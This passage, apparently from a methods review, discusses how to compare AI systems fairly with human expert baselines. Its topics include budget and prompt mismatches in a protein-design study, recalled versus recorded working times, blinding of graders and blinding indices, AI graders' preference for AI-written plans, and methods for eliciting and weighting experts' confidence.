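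For that campaign, Claude had 24 hours, up to 2,500 hours of processing on H100 chips, and no limit on the text it could generate or the number of sub-agents it could start. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) puts the computing budget at $10,000 per target. According to the technical report, the competitions had different design budgets per team and different rules on permitted formats, but the report gives no figures for the entrants' computing or working time. The entrants included non-experts as well as expert groups, and some probably spent far less than Claude's budget.

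Claude also had a prompt of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of it was scientific guidance, such as which design programs to use and how to rank candidates. An inexperienced entrant would have gained a lot from that third. The rest covered matters such as pacing the budget, supervising sub-agents and checking results. Anthropic revised those parts over test campaigns until the model reliably used its whole budget. Claude's reading list included the results of the RBX1 competition. Claude had to check that its designs were original, so it could not copy a winner, but it could learn from what had worked and failed.

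The 40% figure also comes from a single campaign of 30 designs. Over three campaigns, 28 of 90 designs bound (31%), or 23 of 90 (26%) under the competition's own counting rule. Compared with 9 of 245, the gap is still far too large to be chance, but RBX1 gave an unusually lopsided result. On another target, TREM2, 72 of 90 designs bound, compared with 36 of 94 competition entries, and two of the six targets with competitions showed no clear difference.

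A separate test compared equal numbers of designs. Another automated workflow had submitted ten TREM2 designs, and nine bound. In each of Claude's three campaigns, nine or ten of its ten highest-ranked designs bound, so the two performed about equally.

For RBX1, Shanehsazzadeh also had the competition's winning design remade and measured alongside Claude's. Claude's top design bound at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar and the winner at 45 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). This is better evidence that Claude can produce an excellent design than the hit rates are, because it compares the competition's best design with the one Claude had ranked first before any testing. But it does not show what the winning team would have made with $10,000 of computing and access to the competition results.

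Anthropic concludes that Claude can design binders as well as leading human experts, or better. That goes further than its technical report, in which Shanehsazzadeh calls the competition comparison "not a controlled benchmark" and does not claim that experts with the same tools and budget would do worse. To test Anthropic's conclusion, an evaluator could give experienced designers the same guidance, reading list, computing budget and quota of 30 designs as Claude. A few working weeks, with the hours recorded, would be fairer than the same 24 hours, because people sleep and cannot start a team of sub-agents.

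### How long did the human really take?

Claims about saved time also need a human baseline, and evaluators often get it by asking people to recall how long their work took. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, tested a system that turns a scientist's description of a problem into a working computer simulation. Twelve scientists submitted 72 problems that they had already solved and reported how long each had taken to set up. On the 58 problems that the system solved flawlessly, its median set-up time was 11 minutes and the scientists' was three days. Yang calls this a 390-fold saving.

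That ratio assumes 24-hour days, so that three days are 4,320 minutes, or about 390 times 11 minutes. If the scientists meant three eight-hour working days, the ratio falls to about 130, and it would fall further if they also taught, answered email or waited for other jobs to finish during that time. Yang acknowledges that the scientists reported their own times without a standard protocol, and treats the ratio as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Yang is the sole author and is from the company developing the system, although an independent coordinator ran the benchmark.

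The two times may also cover different work. A scientist's three days may include deciding what to simulate and discovering which details mattered. By the time the system received the problem, its owner had already solved it and knew how to describe it. The figure also leaves out the 14 problems where the system failed, rejected the problem or produced a result that needed checking. Yang separately estimates that checking one problem's mathematics by hand would take a person two to four hours, which would make the system only 10 to 20 times faster. Checking the mathematics is a different task from setting up the whole simulation, so the estimated saving depends heavily on which human work the evaluator times.

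Recorded working times can differ greatly from typical estimates. For the chemical analysis described earlier, Anthropic writes that a chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes per sample, but the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing per NMR spectrum. Claude took 23 minutes on the NMR data, so it looks faster than the typical figure but more than ten times slower than the recorded one. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the typical figure covers both kinds of data and Claude also interpreted the results and wrote a report. A more useful measure for the laboratory may be how much of a chemist's time the model saves, minus the time spent checking its work.

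Evaluators can avoid most of this by having people do the task while software records when they are working. They should then report hands-on time separately from total elapsed time, and count failed attempts by both the experts and the model.

The mismatches in these studies favour different sides:

| Mismatch | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can choose or reword their question | Human | Asai and colleagues; Lozano and colleagues |
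| Experts can read whole papers, the model only abstracts | Human | Lozano and colleagues |
| Experts have software that opens the file, and the model must decode it | Human | Anthropic, chemical analysis |
| Developers refine the model's prompt on trial runs, with no equivalent for the experts | Model | Lozano and colleagues; Shanehsazzadeh |
| The model can read earlier competitors' results | Model | Shanehsazzadeh |
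| The model writes longer answers, and graders reward coverage | Model | Asai and colleagues |
| Pay encourages people to guess, but the headline score rewards declining | Model | Skarlinski and colleagues |
| The evaluator counts a remembered day of work as 24 hours | Model | Yang |

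## Who should be blinded to what, and does the blinding hold?

Even when the experts and the model get equivalent materials, what people in the study know can bias the comparison. A chemist who has seen the model's answer may copy it. A grader who knows that a machine wrote a plan may score it lower or higher for that reason. Blinding hides such information, and what to hide from each person depends on their job in the study.

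### Participants, graders and everyone else

Baseline participants should not have the correct answer, but it can leak. In the invented study, a spectrum file named after its compound would give the answer away. Participants also should not see the model's output before they answer, since people tend to stay close to a suggestion they have just read. A study can show them the output on purpose, but then it measures how chemists perform with AI help.

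The experts should not see each other's answers either. In the invented study, three chemists do each task. If the second and third could see the first one's answer and mostly went along with it, the 120 attempts would hold little more information than 40. The average might hardly change, but it would look much more certain than it is.

The hypothesis is harder to hide. A chemist who hears that the study will show whether AI can replace chemists may try unusually hard or lose interest. The evaluator can describe the study as research on how people and software interpret spectra, without saying which result anyone expects.

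Evaluators can't hide from participants whether they have an AI tool. A drug trial can use a placebo, but a chemist would quickly recognize a dummy chatbot. People without the tool may feel disadvantaged and people with it may expect to do well, so part of any difference in their results could come from motivation. Evaluators can still hide from participants which of two AI systems they are using, and hide from graders which participants had AI.

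The source of each output is the main thing to hide from graders, but other details should be hidden too. The evaluators in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) knew only that they were comparing two conversational AI systems. The transcripts carried random codes, came in a different order for each evaluator, and had no formatting marks or length counts. Evaluators did not know that the transcripts came in pairs on the same scenario, and none scored both halves of a pair. The researchers also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, to limit the effect of prior expectations. Blinding is harder with a human baseline, because the person's writing and the model's must also be made to look alike.

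Some outputs need a third person to carry them out before anyone can score them. A technician may quietly fix a missing step in a protocol they believe came from a professor, but follow a machine's protocol to the letter. To reduce this bias, the evaluator can send out plans under code numbers and set one rule for how much the technician may repair. Software that carries out the work can be blinded too. In *TasteVal*, both people and models direct an AI coding agent, and the agent doesn't need to be told which is directing it.

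The analyst makes choices that can change the result, such as whether abandoned attempts count as wrong. In the invented study, that choice changed the chemists' score from 55% to 66%. Renaming the groups A and B would not hide much from the analyst, because one group has 40 answers and the other has 120. It is safer to write down the rules for these choices before the data arrive.

### Thirty-two physics proposals

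*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded comparison of humans and AI at planning a research project, a task with no right answer. Experts supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each of eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic wrote a one-page plan without AI. A student from outside the specialty gave the same title, background and goal to mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, using a fixed prompt, and kept the first answer from each. This produced 8 human plans and 24 AI plans.

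All 32 plans followed one template of under 300 words: the title, a sentence of background, a sentence on the goal, and a method of at most five steps with a time for each. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans. Four human graders, all faculty members or senior postdocs, and two AI graders scored every plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. They also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one.

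| Who wrote the plan | Human graders | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Average of the AI plans | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |

The human graders rated the two kinds of plan the same overall. But there were only eight human plans and their scores varied a lot, so their average could easily be off by 0.4 points in either direction, and the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers' plan scored higher on five of the eight projects, but one weak plan, about the surroundings of merging black holes, scored 2.4 and lowered their average.

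Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison depends on how much effort each researcher made, citing a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of that correlation follows from arithmetic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. But effort still matters, since a few more hurried researchers would have given AI a clear win.

The four human graders correctly guessed the source of 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human plans. Both main AI graders were right on all 32. None of the graders had been told the ratio of AI to human plans. Because 24 of the 32 plans were from AI, a grader who answered "AI" every time would have been right 75% of the time, while the human graders' overall accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. A single accuracy figure is therefore misleading, and it is better to look at AI and human plans separately.

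Graders suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations or had round-number timelines. Some also took a tidy five-step structure as a sign of AI, although the template asked everyone for up to five steps. They suspected a human when they saw "we", citations with an author and year, or jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". Sometimes the mention of a particular survey or satellite made them think of a specific institute.

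The four human graders were among the paper's authors, so they presumably knew what the study was for and may have known some of the people who wrote the plans. If a grader recognises a colleague's project, a template will not hide the source. Each grader also saw all four plans for every project, which makes the odd one out easier to spot, and guessed the source before scoring. None of this shows that the graders were unfair, and their nearly equal averages suggest no strong loyalty to either side. But outside graders who each saw one plan per project would have left less doubt.

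### Did the grammar pass change the human baseline?

Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT copyedit the human plans, with the instruction to "Correct typo and grammar mistakes, with minimal change to the content". This probably affected the comparison a little. The baseline measures researchers who plan without AI and then have AI clean up their English. For someone writing in a second language, that could noticeably raise the score for clarity. It may also have made some plans read more like AI, and graders mistook 28% of the human plans for AI. Without scores for the uncorrected plans, the size of either effect is unknown.

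The pass also left big clues to who wrote each plan. The paper prints the four plans for a project on what might have driven cosmic inflation. The researcher's goal begins "This internship tackles", and that plan takes 12 to 16 weeks. The AI plans take 12, 15 and 20 months, and ChatGPT's ends with a journal article and a conference talk. A grader can tell these apart without noticing the writing style. The researcher was apparently planning an internship, and nobody had told the models that, so the difference in scope also reflects a difference in what each side was given.

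### Measuring whether blinding held

Clinical trials have the same problem. Researchers ask patients to guess whether they received the treatment or the placebo, then turn the guesses into an index. Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004, is the share of right guesses in a group minus the share of wrong ones. If everyone must choose one of two answers and a share p of the guesses are right, then 1 − p are wrong, and

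index = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if people do no better than chance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. For the human graders in the physics study, it is 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58 for AI plans and 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44 for human plans. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists two rough cutoffs for good blinding, a strict one of ±0.2 and a looser one of ±0.3. Both physics figures are well outside even the looser range, so the graders were not really blind.

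The index assumes that people with no information would guess each source equally often, which is a weakness when one source is more common than the other. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues re-analyse, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture and 19 of the 21 who had the sham version guessed that theirs was real. Both groups believed nearly the same thing, so their beliefs could hardly explain a difference in how they fared. Yet the index is 1 for the first group and −0.81 for the second, values that look like a serious failure of blinding.

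*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) compares the groups directly instead. For the physics study, its index is the share of AI plans that graders called AI minus the share of human plans that they called AI, or 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51. This index suits 24 AI plans and 8 human ones better than Bang's does, and leads to the same conclusion here.

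An "unsure" option makes it harder to tell whether blinding held. Bang's blinding index counts these answers in the total but as neither right nor wrong, so each one pulls the result towards zero. Petroff and colleagues advise against the option. In their heart trial, 29% of patients at one site and 72% at another chose "I don't know", a difference the researchers attributed to how staff and patients interacted. A confidence scale keeps more information. Readers in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) chose among five points from "sure it is human" to "sure it is AI", and gave the basis for each answer, including whether it was just a guess.

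Results in other studies vary widely, and the kind of output seems to matter. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed an initial measurement of heart function from either an AI system or a sonographer. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material from either an AI system or a junior colleague. Both groups most often answered "unsure" when asked which source they had reviewed. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* and *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* used written answers, the latter to essay questions from a medical school.

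| Study | What graders saw | Bang's index, AI outputs | Bang's index, human outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI* | Heart measurements | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions* | Material from brain scans | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* | Medical school essays | −0.10 | 0.13 |
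| Liu and colleagues | One-page physics plans | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| *Chatbots versus retina specialists* | Answers about the retina | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Measurements are easier to blind than written advice because they have no prose style. Blinding can sometimes hold for prose too, as it did for the essays, though that result comes from only 68 guesses. Length probably often gives the source away. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on drug treatment, each grader spotted at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers. The median length of those answers was 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. The headache specialists in the previous section, who worked to a shared word limit, guessed right 64% of the time.

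### Does a correct guess mean a biased score?

Petroff and colleagues describe the purpose of blinding as preventing knowledge of the group from affecting the outcome. That purpose can still be met when a grader realises that a plan came from a model, because the grader can still mark it fairly. The grader may even have guessed the source from the plan's quality. For example, a plan with an impossible timeline looks like AI to many graders, and it also deserves a low mark for feasibility.

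Equal average scores do not prove that the physics graders were fair either. They may have marked both kinds of plan honestly, or a preference for one kind may have cancelled out a real advantage of the other.

An evaluator can start by separating the human-written text from the AI-written text and, within each group, comparing the scores of what the grader guessed was human with the scores of what the grader guessed was AI. Suppose the chemists in the invented study also write a paragraph to explain each answer, and a grader scores it from 1 to 5. Among the chemists' paragraphs, those the grader takes for human average 3.9, and those the grader takes for AI average 3.3. The gap suggests bias against AI, but the paragraphs taken for AI may simply be worse.

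To find out, the evaluator can show the same paragraphs to new graders and tell each grader, at random, that a paragraph was written by a chemist or by the model. If scores under the two labels still differ by 0.6 points, the label caused the difference, since the text is identical. If they differ by 0.1, most of the original gap came from the writing. This gives some graders false information, so the evaluator should tell them afterwards. Liu and colleagues report scores only by true source and did not try false labels, so their study cannot show whether the correct guesses affected the scores.

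### What people do when they know the source

False labels change judgments, at least about literature. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. Both people and models were more likely to choose a passage when it was labelled as human, and the effect was larger for models. When AI passages were falsely labelled as human, the models chose them 64.1% of the time. Describing the AI as "award-winning" did not remove the effect. Scientists using a detailed rubric may be less influenced by labels than readers judging style.

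An experiment by Fiedler and Döpke is closer to science. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators of academic texts in German favoured the versions labelled as human-written, even when the label was wrong. The university lecturers in that research correctly identified only 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, according to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of how well people recognise AI content. Labels may therefore influence evaluators even when they can barely tell AI texts from human ones.

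The chemistry evidence suggests the opposite. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, asked experienced medicinal chemists to rate answers from human experts and from a model trained on chemistry. With the sources visible, the model scored 4.5 for accuracy and the experts 4.7. In a separate blind comparison, the model scored 4.3 and the experts 4.7. The model's blind scores were 0.1 or 0.2 lower on all five measures, while the experts' were the same on four and 0.1 higher on creativity.

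Blinding widened the experts' lead on accuracy, feasibility and usefulness, and turned the model's narrow leads on creativity and reasoning into narrow deficits. Malikussaid and Nuha write that blinding narrowed the gap, which contradicts their own figures. With only five raters, chance could explain changes this small. If the effect is real, these chemists rated the model more generously when they knew which work it had produced.

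Hazra and colleagues measured people's edits instead of their scores. They gave 297 people with a computing background three abstracts each to improve for an imaginary conference. Some people got published abstracts by human authors, others got GPT-4o's versions, and half of each group learned the source. In human-written abstracts, people changed about 310 characters when they did not know the source and 248 when they did. For AI abstracts, the figures were 245 and 211.

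Only the first drop was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.045). The two drops do not clearly differ from each other, so the data do not really support Hazra and colleagues' conclusion that disclosure mainly affects how people treat human writing. A safer reading is that telling people the source made them edit somewhat less. Disclosure did not clearly change the quality of the result. Reviewers, who did not know the source, accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts in all four groups.

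These studies give no fixed correction for unblinded scores, because knowing the source can favor the human, favor the machine or just change how much effort people make.

### AI graders that prefer AI writing

Hiding the labels is even less effective when the grader is a model. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored AI plans about 0.9 points above human ones and preferred the AI plans on all eight projects. Both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest average, so they did not each favour their own company's model. Their scores for the human plans were close to the human graders' scores, so they disagreed with the human graders almost entirely about the AI plans.

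Liu and colleagues also had an AI grader, Codex 5.5 Pro, score the plans before it was asked about their source. The gap was still 1.0 points, so the question did not cause it. But Codex recognised AI writing perfectly when asked, and it may have responded to the same features when scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that recognised only 67% of the AI plans, had a gap of about 0.5 points. With so few models, it may be a coincidence that the one with weaker recognition had the smaller gap.

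Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, but the task has no ground truth, so a disagreement between human and AI graders does not show which is wrong. The scores do support their reading, because the gap was 1.1 to 1.2 points for clarity and for resources, where tidy steps and long lists of tools help, and only 0.6 to 0.8 for methods and feasibility, which depend more on the physics. However, part of the gap may come from AI graders applying the rubric literally, since it gives full marks to a plan that specifies its data, software and computing needs precisely.

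This finding could be consistent with the literary experiment, in which AI graders favoured passages labelled as human-written. That experiment measured a response to the label, while this study measured a response to the writing itself. An AI grader could have both preferences, and removing the labels would only deal with the first.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar preference for AI ideas when AI graders rated the novelty of hypotheses from 1 to 9. DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so there are no expert ratings for the same comparison. But on the hypotheses that both groups rated, the correlation between AI and scientist ratings never exceeded 0.35. The AI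 graders gave nearly all of them fairly good marks, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks.

The choice between human and AI graders can change the result of a comparison with human experts. In the physics study, human graders rated the AI and the experts about equally, while AI graders rated the AI clearly higher. An evaluator who uses an AI grader should therefore have experts re-score a sample of both the human and the model outputs.

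### What the remedies take away

Having graders score the plans before they guess the source is the easiest remedy, and it removes no information from the plans. It works best if graders score the whole set before anyone mentions the source, because a grader who has to guess after the first plan will look for clues in the second. Graders can still guess privately.

Templates and length limits remove obvious clues to whether a person or a model wrote a plan, but they also affect the plan's quality. A plan with four fixed headings and a few numbered steps is already fairly clear, so the template may hide a real difference in how well people and models organise their ideas. A 300-word limit penalises whoever had more worth saying. If a laboratory would really receive a three-page plan from its scientist and a ten-page one from the model, it can't learn which to prefer by comparing one-page versions.

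Removing citations can strengthen blinding, but it also makes answers harder to evaluate. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) randomly assigned evaluators to see answers with or without citations, because citations could reveal which system had written an answer. Its main analysis used the version without them. Yet evaluators also had to judge how authoritative the sources were and how easily they could verify the answer, which is hard to do without citations. Running both versions is a sensible compromise, because it shows how much evaluators' preferences depend on citations. In the physics study, citations were one of the best signs of a human author, and also a way to check that a method had worked before.

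Having one model rewrite every text, human and AI, would hide style more thoroughly than the grammar pass did, but it could also clarify a vague sentence, soften a warning or remove a detail that showed real experience. An evaluator who does this should ask the original writers to confirm that the rewrite kept their meaning, and have some graders score the originals. Rewriting would also help test whether the AI graders were responding to style. If their one-point gap disappeared once the human plans were equally polished, while the human graders' scores barely changed, then the AI graders' preference was for the style.

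## How should experts be asked how sure they are?

Two chemists can get the same mark for naming the right compound, even though one recognised the spectrum at once and the other chose between two candidates. The difference matters to anyone who acts on their answers, because a chemist who knows which answers are uncertain can run another test on those. Evaluators therefore often ask baseline participants to rate how sure they are, but the usual question, "How confident are you?", can mean several things.

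### What the rating is about

Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms that look identical in an ordinary NMR spectrum. Suppose that one task in the invented study uses such a compound, that the answer key names one of the two forms, and that the evaluator also asks how pure the sample is. Within five minutes, a chemist has worked out everything except which form it is. Four reasonable questions about the chemist's uncertainty then get very different answers:

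| What the rating refers to | Example wording | This chemist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this answer is right | How likely is it that the compound you named is the correct one? | 50% |
| Difficulty of the task | How hard would this be for a chemist who interprets spectra every week? | Easy, up to the last step |
| Whether the inputs are enough | Could anyone identify the compound from this spectrum alone? | No |
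| Spread of a numerical estimate | What are the lowest and highest plausible values for the purity? | 85% and 95% |

If the form asks only for confidence from 1 to 5, one chemist in this position might choose 5, because everything the spectrum can show is clear. Another might choose 3, because the final choice is a random guess. The evaluator would think they disagree when they don't. *SciPredict* avoids this by collecting separate ratings for confidence, difficulty and feasibility.

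Some wordings also ask about the person instead of the answer. "How confident do you feel with spectra like this?" asks about the chemist's general self-assurance, which may not predict accuracy. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which concerns forecasts of whether published findings replicate, summarises earlier evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. It also notes some evidence that confidence in a particular judgement is informative. The question should therefore ask about a specific answer.

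### Percentages, scales, words and ranges

A percentage is the easiest rating to check. If a chemist writes 70% next to 20 answers, about 14 of them should be right. Many experts dislike putting numbers on their judgement. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies where possible because people misread them less. A chemist could imagine 100 spectra that felt like the one in front of them and estimate how many they would get right.

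A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. An evaluator could read it as 80% by dividing 4 by 5, or as 75% by spreading the five ratings evenly from 0 to 100%. The chemist who gave it may have meant "fairly sure" and had 60% in mind. If 65% of the answers rated 4 turn out to be right, the chemists were overconfident by 15 points on the first reading, overconfident by 10 on the second, and underconfident by 5 on the third. The evaluator can't solve this by defining a 4 afterwards as "right 65% of the time", because every rating would then be perfectly calibrated by definition.

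The evaluator can still use the order of the ratings, by checking whether answers rated 4 are right more often than answers rated 3. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' average confidence was 3.58 out of 5 when their judgement was correct and 3.46 when it was wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.056, and between familiarity with the topic and correctness it was 0.013. These experts apparently had little idea which of their judgements were good, although part of the problem could be that one person's 4 was another's 3. Pooling ratings from people who use the scale differently hides some of what each person knew about their own accuracy. Printing a range beside each step, such as "60 to 80%" beside 4, would reduce this problem.

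The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, does the same with words. Its 2010 guidance for authors defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100%, "very likely" as 90 to 100%, and "about as likely as not" as 33 to 66%. A separate confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", describes how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. This lets authors rate how likely a claim is to be true separately from how well it is supported.

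The confidence scale is useful for questions that *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) calls "verification-poor". Its example is the stability of a system of Atlantic currents, where nobody can rerun the experiment and scientists have to weigh conflicting evidence. The spectra in the invented study have known answers, so describing confidence in words instead of percentages would only lose detail. "Likely" covers both 70% and 95%, but a chemist who says 95% should be wrong far less often than one who says 70%.

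For a numerical estimate, people can give a range and say how likely it is to contain the true value, but they usually make the range too narrow. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), ranges that people are 90% sure contain the true value typically do so about half the time, and earlier studies disagree on whether experts do better than novices. The error also depends on the confidence level requested. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, cite an experiment in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide.

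Another format divides all possible answers into bins and asks for the probability of each. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) found that this worked better than asking for a 90% range, whatever the width of the bins. It takes experts more effort, since they must give ten probabilities for a purity question with ten bins.

### The four-step question

Research on expert elicitation (collecting specialists' judgements in a form others can check) offers a shorter method. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked experts for four numbers: a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the truth. The older three-step version fixes the confidence level in advance, usually at 80% or 90%, and the expert gives a range to match.

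Letting experts choose their own level produces ranges that are hard to compare, so the analyst stretches or shrinks them all to a common one. With lower limit L, upper limit U, best guess B, stated confidence C and common level S, the new limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose a chemist estimates the purity at between 80% and 95%, with a best guess of 90% and 60% confidence in the range. At a common confidence level of 80%, S/C is 80/60, or 1.33, and the range becomes 76.7% to 96.7%. This assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which is only an approximation, and the analyst has to cap the upper limit at 100%. The chemist should see the adjusted range and have a chance to correct it.

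Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried the method on groups of 21, 24 and 34 experts in public health or ecology. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points. Two of the studies suggest that four steps work better than three, but the estimated benefit ranges from almost nothing to large.

In Hemming and colleagues' guide, experts give the lowest and highest values before their best guess, so that they think about the extremes first. Mandel and colleagues tested that order on members of the public in Canada and the United States. It made no clear difference to the accuracy of the best guess in eight of nine comparisons, though pooling all three experiments showed a small gain. The order also made no difference to how well the ranges performed. Ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so only 62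 to 67% of the time. An evaluator who needs the limits anyway may as well ask for them first, but shouldn't expect this to improve accuracy much.

Some experts also give limits for a probability, for example "between 50% and 80%, most likely 70%". When the question is whether one compound is correct, the answer is either right or wrong, so nothing can confirm either limit. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, still suggest asking for limits because doing so may improve the middle number. They say this has not been tested enough, and they would use only the middle number in later analysis. A baseline study that is short of time can probably leave the limits out.

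### Revising after discussion

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) builds a group procedure around these questions. Experts first research each question and give a private estimate. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's estimates under code names, and the experts discuss their evidence and any differences in how they interpreted the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates. The experts don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to follow a senior colleague.

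Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol by asking 76 people about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Thirteen of the questions could later be checked against measurements. Fifty-eight people, in eight groups, stayed for the second round. The median group's 80% ranges contained 69% of the true values before discussion and 77% after, a difference of one question out of 13. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall.

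Some of the gain came from catching mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per survey tow and changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. But the study had no control group that revised without discussion, so a second look alone might have helped just as much. Participants' ratings of their own expertise were almost unrelated to their accuracy.

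For a human expert baseline, the private estimates from the first round show how individual experts perform, and the revised estimates from the second show how they perform after consulting colleagues. If the three invented chemists assigned to a task discussed it before answering, their 55% would be the score of a small team. An evaluator can collect both sets of estimates, provided that the experts answer privately first.

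More controversially, the IDEA guide averages everyone's lower limits and everyone's upper limits. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call that a severe mistake. In their example, one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, so the average is 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. They prefer to average the full probability distributions, which in this case would spread the probability between 0 and 11. In the IDEA guide, Hemming and colleagues acknowledge studies in which averaging the limits did poorly, but keep the method mainly because it is simple.

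### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke's method, the classical model, uses questions with known answers to decide whose uncertainty estimates to trust. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts usually give three values for each quantity, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They do this for the questions of interest and for calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst has or will soon have.

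The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the true values would be if the expert's probabilities were correct. With ten calibration questions, about one answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges. Three or more would fall outside by chance 7% of the time, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The full score also counts how many answers fall below and above the expert's middle value. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight. Statistical accuracy varies far more between experts than information does, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges.

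Cooke and colleagues compared this weighting with equal weights in 49 studies, which included 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 studies because they gave narrower ranges, although they were modestly less statistically accurate. Cooke invented the method, which is a reason for some caution, but the data are public.

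In the invented study, the evaluator knows all 40 answers, so every task can serve as a calibration question. Weighting the chemists' answers would give the score of a panel that relies on its best judges of uncertainty, so that score shouldn't replace the plain average as a measure of typical chemists. The classical model is more useful for tasks without an answer key, where the evaluator could mix in a few questions with known answers. Those questions have to resemble the real task closely, because someone who is well calibrated about melting points may still judge a research plan poorly.

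### When to collect the rating

A rating collected before the chemist starts work is a forecast of the chemist's own success. It would help a laboratory learn whether its chemists can tell in advance which samples to send to a specialist. A rating collected straight after the answer applies to that answer and reflects any trouble the chemist had, so it is usually the one to compare with a model's rating. If chemists see other people's answers before they rate their own, the rating also reflects how many colleagues agreed. Hanea and colleagues report that the IDEA protocol, the classical model and a third established method all require experts to make their first judgement privately.

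People can't reliably recall how sure they were once they know the right answer. A chemist who wavered between two compounds and picked the right one may remember having been confident all along. The form should lock and timestamp each rating before showing any feedback. Chemists should give a rating after every task, because a rating collected at the end of the day depends on memory even if nobody has revealed the answers. If a chemist changes an answer before locking it, the form should clear the old rating. If a study later gives the chemists AI, it should collect a second rating and keep the first.

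### Practice, pay and declining to answer

Most protocols recommend practice questions, though Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training improves experts' judgements under these protocols. They suggest mixing questions from the field with neutral ones, such as weather forecasts. In the invented study, two practice spectra from outside the set of 40 would be enough to explain the form, and the chemists should see the answers to them afterwards. Another possible exercise is dividing probability among bins. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, people who did this first went on to consider a broader range of values when they gave ordinary 90% ranges.

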